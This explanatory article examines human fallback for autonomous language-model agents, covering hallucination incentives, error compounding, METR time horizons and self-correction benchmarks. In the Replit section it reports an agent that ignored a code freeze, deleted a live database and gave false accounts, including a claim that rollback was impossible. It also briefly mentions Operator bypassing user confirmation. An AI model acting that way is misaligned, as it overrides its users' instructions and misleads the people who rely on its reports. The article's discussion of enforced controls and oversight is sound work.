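# Human fallback for autonomous language-model agents, and the problem of correcting the most competent component

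## What are an autonomous agent, a hallucinated step and a human fallback?

An autonomous agent, as software companies now use the term, is a language model that runs in a loop without a person prompting each step. The model picks an action, a program carries it out and returns the result as text, and the model picks again until its output marks the task as done. Chrysos, Li and colleagues list scheduling meetings, booking travel, managing workflows and assisting in scientific research among the uses in *Agentic AI in the Wild*. Language models are prone to hallucination, which is output that states or assumes something false or unsupported as if it were known. The usual precaution against agents' mistakes is a human fallback, a person who receives the work, or who can stop or undo it, when the agent fails or may be failing. People disagree about whether a system with a human fallback still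 deserves the word "autonomous". A more practical difficulty is that the person has to notice or repair errors that the agent did not, which gets harder as agents come to outperform the people who check them.

### The loop

Suppose a company uses an agent to process its supplier invoices. The agent must read each invoice, match it to a purchase order, check the amount and pay. The system has four parts: the language model, a database of orders and past payments, a few fixed rules (such as never paying the same invoice number twice), and an accounts clerk who used to do the whole job by hand.

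An invoice for €4,180 arrives from a packaging supplier. The model's working text begins with the goal, which is to pay the invoice if it is in order, and a list of the tools the model can use. The model writes a short plan to find the order, compare the totals and pay. Then it issues a tool call, which is a single action on the outside world. Here, the call searches a database for the order number on the invoice. The search returns a record, which is added to the working text, and the model produces the next step from the whole text. It compares the amounts, pays, and notes that the job is finished. The full sequence of steps and results is the trajectory of that run.

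*Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Buyya, 2026) describes the same cycle as a set of functions. At time t, the world is in state S, and the agent receives only a partial observation of it, O. An update rule combines O with the old memory, the previous step's reasoning and the feedback from the last action into a new memory, M. The model samples a plan Z from M and O, then an action A from Z and M. The environment then changes and returns feedback, and the cycle repeats.

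The notation shows where a falsehood can enter. The agent never has the whole state, so it always has gaps to fill, and its action depends on the plan and the memory rather than directly on the world. If the plan at one step contains an invented fact, the update rule copies it into memory at the next, and the formula does not distinguish it from a record that the database returned.

Suppose the search finds no matching order. A careful clerk would phone the purchasing department. The model may do something equivalent, but it may also write that the order must be under the supplier's former name, settle on a similar-looking one, and pay. If a chatbot wrongly wrote "this invoice matches order 7731", a reader could check or ignore it, but the agent transfers €4,180 on the basis of that sentence. Arunkumar and colleagues call this "hallucination in action". Because later steps build on earlier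 ones, the problem tends to get worse as the run gets longer.

### The Replit deletion

In the best-known case, from July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was trying out Replit's coding agent. As Fortune (2025) reported from his posts, he had declared a "code and action freeze" on the project, but the agent still ran commands that wiped a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. According to SFist (2025), the agent had also been told to show all proposed changes before making them, and Lemkin accused it of fabricating reports and user data afterwards. When asked about recovery, the agent replied that a rollback was impossible and that it had destroyed every version of the database. Lemkin tried the rollback anyway and wrote, in a post that LatestLY reproduced, that it worked.

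The deletion went against instructions, but it is hard to know whether a hallucination caused it. When Lemkin questioned the agent, its output attributed the deletion to panic at empty query results, and several outlets treated this as a confession. But the same model was wrong about the rollback, and its explanation of the deletion deserves no more trust than its claim about the rollback.

The statement about the rollback is a much clearer hallucination. The Stack quoted Replit documentation that describes rollbacks as covering database changes too. TechTarget reported that Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the agent "didn't have access to the proper internal docs". The agent apparently lacked this information but gave a definite answer anyway. The deletion caused immediate damage, but Lemkin avoided harm from the false statement only because he tested it. If he had believed it,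 he might have given up on recoverable data.

He could give instructions, read the output, ask questions and restore the data afterwards, but he could not refuse the deletion because the system did not wait for his approval at any step. The freeze and the rule about showing changes were written instructions to the agent, which still had access to the production database. In its own account, SaaStr concluded that critical systems need deployment controls that an agent cannot bypass and recovery procedures that do not rely on the AI system's knowledge.

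Replit took a similar approach to its repairs. Masad announced an automatic separation of development and production databases, better rollback, and a planning-only mode in which the agent cannot touch live code. In Replit's now documented setup, the agent's sessions connect to a development database while the published application uses another. These changes put the live data out of the model's reach without requiring it to have better judgment.

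Nearly everything public about the incident comes from Lemkin's posts and Masad's replies, so the order of events inside the agent is uncertain. Masad did confirm the deletion and called it unacceptable.

### Why a model guesses

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) set out to explain why models give a definite answer instead of saying "I don't know". Their explanation has one part for each stage of training.

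In pretraining, a model learns to reproduce the statistics of a huge body of text. Kalai and colleagues show that this produces errors even if the text contains none. They divide all plausible statements into a valid set V and an error set E, and they imagine a yes-or-no test on whether a statement is valid. Half the test items come from the training text and half are errors drawn at random. Any language model can sit this test: count a statement as "valid" when the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. If c is the share of test items that the model gets wrong, and g is the share of its own output that is false, then

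g ≥ 2c − |V|/|E| − δ

Here δ is the difference between the total probability the model assigns to statements above the threshold and their total probability in the training text. Ordinary pretraining pushes δ towards zero.

The factor of two arises because, by the definition of the threshold, the model generates a false statement that passes as valid with probability greater than 1/|E|, but that statement counts for only half of 1/|E| in the test. True statements to which the model assigns too low a probability have a similar effect. The model still assigns about the right total probability to its low-probability statements, and most of that goes to false statements because they far outnumber the true ones in that group.

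Birthdays are the standard example. Each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones, and no pattern connects names with dates, so a model that has not seen a person's birthday cannot tell the right date from a wrong one. For facts of this kind, the hallucination rate after pretraining should be at least roughly the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Models rarely get country capitals wrong because capitals appear often. A packaging supplier's order number is much more like a birthday, since it is unlikely to appear often in the training text and cannot be inferred from a pattern.

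Later training is meant to remove such errors and does remove many. Kalai and colleagues attribute the remaining errors to scoring. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 5% chance of being right therefore earns 0.05 points on average, while "I don't know" earns zero. If a wrong answer lost L points, guessing would raise the expected score only when the chance of being right exceeded L/(1+L), which is 50% for a penalty of one point and 90% for a penalty of nine. Developers use these scores to choose between models, so they end up favouring models that guess.

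Agents are graded in much the same way. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) note in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that evaluators mostly rank agents by their average rate of task success. An agent that stopped to ask about the missing purchase order would presumably get the same score as one that failed, though Kalai and colleagues ran their experiments only on factual questions.

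In those experiments, published in *Nature* in April 2026 as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues gave 4,326 short factual questions to four frontier models of late 2025: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They added a crude safeguard in which the model answers twice, compares the two answers, and declines to answer if they conflict. With GPT-5, the safeguard lowered accuracy from 49% to 42%, so anyone choosing by accuracy alone would reject it. But the scores in the paper imply that it also cut wrong answers from about 44% of questions to about 14%.

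When the question stated the penalty for errors, the safeguard improved the scores of all four models. Even with the penalty stated, every model without the safeguard scored below zero at penalties of three and nine points, which is worse than declining every question.

Whatever happens inside a language model, it can say that it doesn't know, and training affects how often it does. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a moderate training reward for "I don't know" significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models. The models in the *Nature* experiment also declined to answer more often as the stated threshold rose. *Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) disputes the incentive account. It argues that "guessing" implies an alternative, which a language model lacks because it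 only generates text, so rewards can change only its style. This seems overstated given the results above.

*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that theoretical limits guarantee some hallucination and that bad scoring amplifies it. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a plain-language summary of the 2025 paper by Kalai and colleagues, denies that hallucinations are inevitable, because a model can always abstain. The two positions are closer than they sound, since a model that abstained often enough never to be wrong might be of little use. It is still unclear how far better scoring would reduce hallucination. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that Kalai and colleagues name both missing knowledge and bad incentives as causes but don't separate their effects empirically.

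### Four jobs for a person

If hallucinations persist, the design of the fallback matters. A human can be involved in very different ways, and the clerk in the invoice example could have any of four jobs.

She could approve payments before they go out, so that none proceeds without her decision. Engineers call this a human in the loop. It works only if the surrounding software enforces the wait. Lemkin had asked for approval, but no software enforced his request. Rabanser and colleagues cite another case, in which OpenAI's Operator agent bypassed user confirmation and made an unauthorised purchase. Arunkumar and colleagues describe a shift towards controllers, which are ordinary programs around the model that determine which actions it can take and where a run must stop for a person.

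She could answer questions when the agent stops to ask. The agent's decision to stop is known as escalation, and she hears only about the invoices it brings to her. This takes far less of her time than approving everything, but she misses the worst cases, because when the model has wrongly written "this invoice matches order 7731", the agent has no question to ask her.

She could take over and finish by hand an invoice that the agent has botched or abandoned. To do that, she needs a readable trajectory that shows what the agent has already done, and she must still have the skill to do the work herself.

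Or she could undo the payment afterwards, which is the situation Lemkin was in. This requires no foresight, but the action has to be reversible and someone has to discover the error in time. A company can restore a database from a copy, but it may be unable to recover money sent to the wrong account. Vanlightly, writing about remediation after AI errors, discusses the Replit case alongside one from a few days later, in which Google's Gemini CLI agent deleted a user's files.

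### The puzzle

All four jobs seem sensible while the clerk is better at invoices than the model. Now suppose the model improves until it is the most competent component, reading, matching and checking invoices better than any other part of the system. It still makes mistakes, so which part can correct it?

The database can supply the order, but it cannot show whether "40 cartons" on the invoice and "one pallet" on the order are the same goods. The fixed rules block a second payment on the same invoice number however good the model is, but they do not stop a wrong payment that breaks no rule. The clerk can judge a case that nobody foresaw, but she is assumed to be wrong more often than the model.

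The clerk is in an awkward position. Suppose the model misjudges one invoice in 100, the clerk misjudges three, and their mistakes are independent. If both judge every invoice, they will disagree on about four in 100, and the model will be right in about three of those four. If the clerk has the last word, the error rate rises from 1% to 3%. If she always defers to the model, it stays at 1%, but the same wrong payments go out as if she had never looked.

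## Why do small errors ruin long tasks?

The clerk and the model in the invoice example judge each invoice separately, so a 1% error rate means one wrong payment in 100, and that error doesn't affect the other 99. In many jobs that companies give to agents, however, each step uses the result of the one before. If an agent reconciles a year of payments with a supplier and carries a balance from entry to entry, one wrong entry makes every later balance wrong. With 100 entries, the same 1% error rate spoils most runs.

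### The arithmetic of compounding

Let p be the probability that the agent gets one step right. Assume that p is the same at every step, whatever happened earlier, and that nobody repairs a mistake. The chance of getting two steps right is p × p, and the chance of getting n steps right is

success = p^n

An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time completes a 20-step task 82% of the time and a 100-step task 37% of the time. If it gets each step right 99.9% of the time, it completes the 100-step task 90% of the time.

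To find the longest task that the agent can finish with a success rate s, set p^n equal to s and take natural logarithms:

n = ln s / ln p

For a success rate of s = 50%, this gives a task length of about 69 steps at 99% accuracy per step and 693 steps at 99.9%. When errors are rare, the length is close to 0.69 divided by the error rate per step, so halving the error rate roughly doubles the length.

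People usually cite this arithmetic as a reason for pessimism about agents, but it also means that small gains in accuracy per step greatly lengthen the tasks a model can finish, as *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) points out. Improving from 99% to 99.5%, and then to 99.75%, would look like a negligible gain followed by an even smaller one on a test of single steps, yet each improvement doubles the feasible length. Task length can therefore keep growing exponentially while progress on short tests seems to be stalling.

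### What a checker adds

Now add a checker, which is whatever judges the agent's output: a person, another model, a test or a fixed rule. Let e be the agent's error rate per step, and suppose the checker catches and repairs a share c of the errors before the next step builds on them. An error then survives with probability e(1 − c), and

success = (1 − e(1 − c))^n

With e = 1% and c = 80%, surviving errors fall to 0.2% per step, and success over 100 steps rises from 37% to 82%. This is the arithmetic case for a human fallback. A checker that misses one error in five still makes the feasible task about five times as long, whatever success rate the company wants:

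| Longest run, in steps | 50% success | 80% success | 99% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% errors, no checker | 69 | 22 | 1 |
| 1% errors, checker repairs 80% | 346 | 111 | 5 |
| 0.1% errors, no checker | 693 | 223 | 10 |

As the last column shows, even an agent that makes one error in 1,000 steps can take only about ten steps before its chance of a mistake reaches 1%. This is a concern for anyone who wants to let an agent handle payments unsupervised.

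Only measurement can show whether a person really catches 80% of errors. The formula also leaves out the errors that a checker introduces. If the clerk wrongly "corrects" a right step with probability f, the success rate per step becomes 1 − e(1 − c) − (1 − e)f. With e = 1% and c = 80%, her checking stops helping once she spoils about one correct step in 124. If the agent's error rate drops to 0.1%, that threshold falls to about one in 1,250. As the agent improves, the clerk has fewer errors to repair and more correct steps to spoil, which is why giving her the final decision made things worse in the invoice example.

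Errors are also harder to repair at the end of a run than when they occur. A single final review that repaired 80% of failed runs would raise success over 100 steps to 87%, slightly better than checking each step and with far fewer checks. But by then the payments have gone out, and the reviewer has to trace a wrong balance back through dozens of entries that depend on it, so she would be unlikely to reach the same 80%.

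### Do agents get worse as they go?

Both formulas assume that accuracy stays constant throughout a run. Sinha and colleagues tested this assumption with a task that most people could do on paper. They gave each model a dictionary pairing common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. In each turn the model received a word, looked up its number and added that number to a running total. The task required no outside knowledge or planning, so any failure had to come from carrying out the steps incorrectly.

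Five of the seven models tested, all but the two smallest, were nearly perfect on the first step. Yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without an error. If its accuracy had been constant, it would have been below about 95.5% per turn, which is well below its first-step accuracy. The researchers scored each turn by whether the model updated its previous total correctly, even if that total was already wrong. The decline must therefore have come from the model making new errors at a higher rate, not from carrying forward wrong totals.

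The growing length of the text might have confused the models, or their earlier mistakes might have led to more. To separate these causes, the researchers rewrote the models' past answers and chose how many were wrong. Even with an error-free history, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, so length does some harm. Accuracy at turn 100 fell further as they put more errors into the history, an effect they call self-conditioning. They suggest that training teaches a model to continue a text in the most likely way, and a text full of mistakes is likely to continue with another mistake.

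Larger models could complete far more turns, and length alone barely hurt the largest, such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, over 100 turns. But even these models made more errors after seeing their own earlier errors. Thinking models, which write out their reasoning before they answer, did not have this problem. The thinking versions of Qwen3 kept their accuracy at turn 100 even when every previous answer was wrong. Deleting the earlier turns also helped ordinary models, while asking them to verify their answers solved only part of the problem.

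Thinking also let models do much more in a single turn. Another experiment measured how many words a model could add up in one turn with at least 80% accuracy. Without written reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 could handle no more than six. With it, GPT-5 reached 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. By the compounding formula, GPT-5's result corresponds to roughly one error in 10,000 steps. These models date from mid-2025, and a sum is an unusually tidy task that a model could in theory split into parts.

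Self-conditioning is probably a smaller problem for agents that run on thinking models, although Sinha and colleagues also found it on three more realistic agent benchmarks. Eliminating it would not undo an error already made, such as the false match to order 7731. If a running total is already wrong, a thinking model that adds the next number correctly will still get a wrong total.

### The half-life of an agent

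Steps are hard to count in realistic work, since one agent may write a program in a single step and another in forty. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a results page that the non-profit evaluator METR updates from time to time, instead measures a task's length by the time a human expert needs to complete it. METR runs agents on software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks and fits their success rates with a curve that falls as tasks get longer. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. Its 80% horizon, where the curve crosses 80%, is always shorter.

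The philosopher Toby Ord noticed that the compounding formula fits such data well if it counts human minutes instead of steps (*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, 2025). In this model, the agent has the same chance of failing for each minute the task would take a human. Its success rate then halves with every fixed increase in task length, and the 50% horizon is its half-life. The 80% horizon should be ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 of the half-life, or about a third.

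METR's original results already differed somewhat from this. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, found 80% horizons that were four to six times shorter than the 50% ones. Then in February 2026 Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the constant rate. An analysis by Gus Hamilton had persuaded him. Hamilton used a Weibull curve, a standard tool for studying survival times:

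success = exp(−(t/λ)^k)

Here t is the length of the task and λ sets the scale. The exponent k describes how the hazard, which is the chance of failing in the next minute if nothing has gone wrong so far, changes during the task. The hazard is constant when k = 1, falls when k is below 1, and rises when k is above 1. Hamilton's estimates of k were below 1 for every model, mostly near 0.6, and about 0.37 for humans.

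The choice of curve greatly affects estimates of the length of task an agent can complete with high reliability. If an agent has a 50% horizon of two hours, a constant hazard implies 99% success on tasks of about 1 minute and 44 seconds, while a Weibull curve with k = 0.6 implies 99% success only on tasks of about six seconds. METR's own curve fits slightly better than the Weibull and, by Ord's account, gives a 99% horizon 20 times as long. He concludes that horizons at 99%, the success rate that much useful work requires, are "deeply uncertain".

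Because the curve compares different tasks, a mix of easy and hard ones can produce k < 1 even if the hazard within each task is constant. So k < 1 doesn't show that an agent that survived the first hour can expect an easier second one. Suppose that at every length half the tasks are easy for the agent, with a half-life of eight hours, and half are hard, with a half-life of 30 minutes. The agent completes 58% of the one-hour tasks, 45% of the two-hour tasks and 39% of the three-hour tasks. If all the tasks had the same constant hazard, 58% at one hour would lead to 34% at two and 20% at three. The hazard seems to decline only because the agent fails nearly all the longer hard tasks, so most of its successes at those lengths are on easy tasks.

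Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves a general version of this point. No matter how precisely METR measures a curve of this kind, the curve alone cannot rule out a hazard that rises within each task. Repeated runs of the same task provide more information. If the hazard is constant, two successful runs of a one-hour task are as likely as one successful run of a two-hour task. The two shorter successes are more likely than the longer one if the hazard rises during the task, and less likely if it falls.

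When Zhao applied this test to METR's published runs, no model showed clear evidence of a falling hazard. The test pointed to a rising hazard for all five frontier models in METR's older data. The evidence was weaker in the newer data, where three of the five frontier models that allowed the strictest comparison still showed a rise, but none of the ten did when Zhao kept only the tasks that METR had timed with human attempts.

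This evidence is suggestive at best. The test relies on the assumptions that the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length, and that a two-hour task is like a longer version of a one-hour task. METR's data cannot confirm either assumption. Difficulty for an agent may just grow faster than the time a human needs. Zhao's paper is also a single-author preprint, and AI assistants did much of the mathematics and coding, although Zhao reports checking the proofs and results. Still, Ord's declining hazard looks much less secure than it did in February.

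Whether the risk of an error rises or falls during a run affects where a company should put its checks. If it rises, the clerk should check more often towards the end, or restart the agent from a state she has verified. If it falls, she should concentrate on the first few steps.

### Runs that go well and runs that derail

A better experiment would lengthen the same task. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to this with HORIZON, a benchmark that adds subtasks to simple tasks on websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots. In over 3,100 trajectories from GPT-5 variants and Claude 4 models, success typically held steady or declined slowly at first, then dropped sharply. The compounding formula instead predicts the largest losses at the start. The timing of the drop varied widely. It came after very few added subtasks on websites, and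 later on operating systems and databases.

Accumulated errors are only one possible reason. An added subtask may bring several new steps and more to keep track of, so the longer tasks may also be harder at each step. Wang and colleagues sorted the failures into seven types, several of which can occur in one run. In one type, which fits the formula, an agent builds a table that should exclude deleted records but doesn't, and every later analysis uses the inflated figures. In another, which resembles Lemkin's code freeze, a user tells an agent never to touch the payments part of a database, and much later the agent proposes a change there, even though the instruction is still in its working text. Planning errors and lost constraints of this sort dominated as tasks grew longer. A language model did the sorting at scale, and its results were checked against a human annotator's on only 40 trajectories,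 so the exact shares deserve some caution.

*The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long tasks, reaches a similar view of the formula. It calls independent compounding "a useful null model", meaning a baseline for comparing real agents. One counterexample is Vending-Bench, a test in which an agent runs a simulated vending-machine business for a very long time. Capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs in which it fell into a "meltdown" loop and rarely recovered. These failures had no clear connection to how full the context window was. An average success rate hides this mix of many good runs and a few disastrous ones.

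A single derailment could be better for a human fallback than steady decay. If one derailment causes most of the damage, a person who steps in at that moment could save the whole run without reviewing every step, but she would need a warning. Chen and colleagues cite a study of coding agents that found measurable signs of strain before a failure, but they conclude that nobody can yet reliably predict what sets off a derailment.

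Success can also depend on the task. On tasks that take a human between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If the company knew in advance which tasks the agent would always fail, it could give them to a person and avoid checking the agent's work on them.

### How long a task can agents complete now?

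Time horizons have grown quickly. In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its suite to 228 tasks, including 31 of eight hours or longer, and estimated that the 50% horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024. On its February chart, Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of 14.5 hours and an 80% horizon of 1 hour and 3 minutes. In March, METR (2026) reported that a modelling mistake had inflated the 50% horizons of recent models, and that correcting it lowered some of them by 20%. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, at 16 hours or more, but warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

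On these two figures, Opus 4.6 would complete about half of the jobs that take a human nearly two working days, but still fail one in five of those that take an hour. The 80% figure is not a fully separate measurement, though. METR (2026) notes that its curve has too few parameters to fit the top and the bottom independently, so better results on very hard tasks can lower the 80% horizon. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because that would require many more tasks, most of them very short.

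A horizon of 16 hours describes the difficulty of a task, measured by how long it takes a human, and not how long an agent can work alone. METR says that agents are usually several times faster than humans on the tasks they complete. The human is also someone new to the project, such as a freelancer, who needs longer than an experienced employee. METR's tasks are cleaner than most office work, with clear instructions and automatic scoring.

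Later analyses support the trend more than the individual horizon estimates. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the horizons allowing for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling times changed by less than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could put the horizons off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks of between two and 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI systems. Extending a system's horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

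METR published new results on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose title also describes these capabilities as "getting harder to measure". The new suite has much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review. Models continued to improve on some capabilities but were weaker on work that required judgment. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of the evaluations useful.

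Naam (2026) goes further in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, arguing that forecasts based on METR's chart greatly overestimate what agents can do in real research. He cites internal OpenAI data showing that the 80% horizon on real work grew far more slowly between June and October than those forecasts implied. The objection to the extrapolations is fair, and METR itself warns against reading its benchmark as a measure of ordinary jobs. It also matters for the checker formula, because agents have improved most on tasks where a program can test the result, and companies can often automate the checking of those tasks too. Where no such test exists, the agent makes more mistakes and catching them depends on someone's judgment.

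## Can the agent find and repair its own errors?

The judgment could come from the agent itself, which is present at every step and costs far less than a clerk. To correct an error, the agent would have to notice it, find the step that caused it, and repair that step and everything that depended on it. These tasks can differ greatly in difficulty. Suppose the agent that reconciles a year of payments arrives at a balance €4,180 too low. If it has the supplier's statement, it can notice the error with one comparison. Finding the wrong entry may mean going back through 100 entries, but correcting it and recalculating the balance is then easy. Without the statement, the agent may never notice the error.

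### Asking a model to check its work

Asking a model to review its own answers can make it less accurate. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested this on school maths problems and other questions in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*. The model answered, reviewed its answer for problems, and answered again using that review, with no outside information. GPT-4's accuracy on the maths problems fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round and to 89.0% after two. On a multiple-choice test of common sense, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after one round.

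The clerk's problem also arises when the model checks its own work. At 95.5% accuracy, a review that repaired half of all errors would still lower accuracy if it made more than about one in 42 right answers wrong. In its first round of review, GPT-4 must have done this to at least one in 24.

Earlier studies had reported that self-correction worked. Huang and colleagues found that some of these studies had used the correct answers to decide when to stop, so a right answer could never turn into a wrong one. With the same help, GPT-4's score on the maths problems rose to 97.5%. Someone who already has the correct answers has little need for the model, but the comparison shows that GPT-4 could correct some of its wrong answers and couldn't tell which answers to leave alone.

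Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, tested finding errors separately from repairing them. They collected step-by-step solutions that Google's PaLM 2 model had written for five kinds of reasoning task, and marked the first logical mistake in each. The mistakes were simple, and human labellers almost always agreed on them. Yet the best of the GPT models they tested found them with only 52.9% accuracy, according to Tyen's summary, *Can large language models identify and correct their mistakes?* (2024).

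For the repair test, Tyen and colleagues supplied the location of the error. The model generated eight new versions of the faulty step, and the software picked one that differed from the original and let the model continue from there. This corrected wrong answers more often than it spoiled right ones, even though the model was never given the correct step. They also trained a small model to find mistakes on four of the tasks and tested it on the fifth. It generally did better than a much larger model that was only prompted, so locating errors seems to be a skill that training can improve separately.

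### The blind spot

A model may fail to correct an error because it lacks the necessary knowledge, or because it doesn't use the knowledge it has. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, separated the two by planting the same error in different places. If a user's message contains the claim that 1 + 1 is 3, a model will normally correct it. Tsui put such claims into the model's own output instead and let it continue. He then compared how often it still reached the right answer:

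blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in its own output) / (accuracy with the error in the user's message)

A blind spot of zero means the model corrects both equally well, and a blind spot of one means it never corrects itself. The average was 64.5% across 14 open models that do not write out long reasoning first, and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 41.4%. Appending the word "Wait" after the error reduced the open models' blind spot by 89.3% on average, so they evidently had the knowledge to correct many of these errors.

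Tsui attributes the blind spot to training examples. In the ordinary collections he examined, the median example contained no word that typically introduces a correction, such as "wait" or "however". In two large collections generated by reasoning models, the medians were 30 and 170 such words. Further training on only 5,306 examples of error correction reduced the blind spot by 76%. The difference in training examples may also help explain why thinking models were less prone to repeat their own errors in the running-total experiment.

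Planted errors probably overstate how much the blind spot matters in practice. When Tsui took errors that models had made and left uncorrected, and presented them as the user's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. In most of the other cases, the models may not have known the right answer. If a model has invented an order number, for example, rereading it will not reveal the real one.

### Diagnosing a whole run

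An agent's trajectory is harder to check than a short answer because it mixes reasoning with searches, tool calls and their results. *AgentHallu* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) collected 693 trajectories from seven agent frameworks, software packages for running a language model in a loop with tools. In 443 of them, a hallucination had led to a plausible but wrong result. Human annotators marked the responsible step, the earliest one whose correction would have made the result right. The researchers then asked 13 language models whether each trajectory contained a hallucination and where it began.

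GPT-5 was the best at noticing hallucinations. It judged 70.6% of the runs correctly, a modest improvement on the 64% it would have scored by calling every run hallucinated. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best at locating the error, but it named the right step in only 41.1% of the hallucinated runs, compared with 32.7% for GPT-5 and 8.7% for random guessing. Showing GPT-5 the run one step at a time raised its score to 42.7% but more than tripled the text it had to process. With the ordinary prompt, GPT-5 located the error in 40.3% of runs with up to five steps but only 23.9% of those with 11 or more.

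The models did worst on tool-use errors, such as a missing call or a wrong argument. The paper's abstract gives 11.6% as the best model's accuracy on these errors, but in its detailed results that figure is the average of five proprietary models. The best of the five, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored 19.4%. GPT-5 scored 4.9%, which is below random guessing.

Liu and colleagues deliberately chose difficult cases by leaving out every run on which four language models had agreed, which removed many of the obvious errors. Human annotators had the correct answers, but they initially agreed on the responsible step in only 77.9% of cases. On the other hand, most of the agents ran on GPT-4o or GPT-4.1, so the 13 models were diagnosing other models' runs. If Tsui's blind spot carries over to agents, they might do worse on their own runs.

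Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentProcessBench*, tested newer models and included longer runs. Experts labelled 8,509 agent steps in 1,000 trajectories as correct, neutral or wrong. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash in thinking mode, labelled 81.6% of the steps correctly and scored 65.8% on locating the first error in each run. The second figure is not directly comparable with the much lower 41.1% in AgentHallu, because AgentProcessBench also awards a point when a run has no errors and the model finds none, whereas AgentHallu scores location only on runs that contain a hallucination.

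More encouragingly, the length of a run made little difference to Gemini 3 Flash. It scored 70.4% on search questions that took agents fewer than four steps on average, and 63.6% on customer-service conversations that took about 14. The tasks also differ in other ways, so this is only weak evidence that long runs have become easier to diagnose.

Fan and colleagues examined two models' mistakes in detail and found that both labelled too many steps as correct. This is the more dangerous bias if a company relies on an agent to report its own errors, because a clerk never hears about a wrong payment that the agent has approved. Training on 800 of the labelled runs raised one model's accuracy on the steps of the other 200 from 55.3% to 74.6%.

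### Why silent tool failures are hard to notice

Many tools return an error message when they fail, but some return a wrong result that looks normal. *Tools Fail* (Sun, Min and colleagues, 2024) studied how language models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, handle such silent failures. The models received 300 arithmetic problems along with calculator results that had a replaced digit, a changed magnitude or a flipped sign. They tended to copy the wrong result and invent a justification for it, and their accuracy often fell well below what they achieved without a calculator.

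To notice a silent failure, an agent needs some expectation of what the result should be. For example, 120 × 131 must be more than 12,000 and end in zero, so 1,572 is clearly wrong. But agents mostly use tools to get information they don't have. If a search for the packaging supplier's order returns nothing, the order may not exist, the agent may have searched for the wrong number, or the database may be incomplete. The empty result looks the same in each case, but the agent should report a missing order, correct a wrong number, and look elsewhere if the database is incomplete.

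A simple warning that the calculator could be wrong raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 46% to 81% when the model wrote out its reasoning. GPT-4's rose from 86% to 89%. But these models could do much of the arithmetic themselves once they stopped trusting the calculator. An agent warned about the order database would have reason to doubt it but no other way to find the order.

Newer models still have trouble finding errors. In *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash judged agent runs with planted faults. It caught every run in which the agent had drifted from its goal, but only 18% of those with corrupted tool content. The paper is a single-author preprint, and its agents ran mostly on small models.

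### When outside feedback arrives

An agent can correct its errors much more easily when it receives information it did not produce. If it writes a program with a syntax error, the compiler, which translates the program into a form a computer can run, rejects it with a message that usually includes a line number. The agent then knows roughly where the error is and can keep trying until the message disappears. A failed test also reveals an error, but the cause may lie many steps earlier. A user's complaint may be vague or mistaken, and may come weeks after the agent has finished.

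Dubey tested such feedback on a working agent. When an automatic check flagged a run, his software returned the agent to the last step at which it had gathered facts and let it continue. This recovered 45% of the failures, compared with 16% when the agent just tried again. Overall success rose from 52% to 73%, and each run required about one extra model call. The most effective feedback identified the failed check but did not include the correct values. As in the experiment by Tyen and colleagues, the agent could often repair an error once something else had detected it and provided a place to restart, though more than half of the failures remained.

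Rolling back the agent's text does not undo actions such as sending a wrong email or deleting a file, the examples Fan and colleagues give. In the invoice case, a bank will probably reject a badly formed account number at once, and the agent can correct it before any money moves. But if the agent pays against the wrong order, the bank has no reason to object. The company may not discover the mistake until a supplier sends a reminder a month later, and it then has to get the money back.

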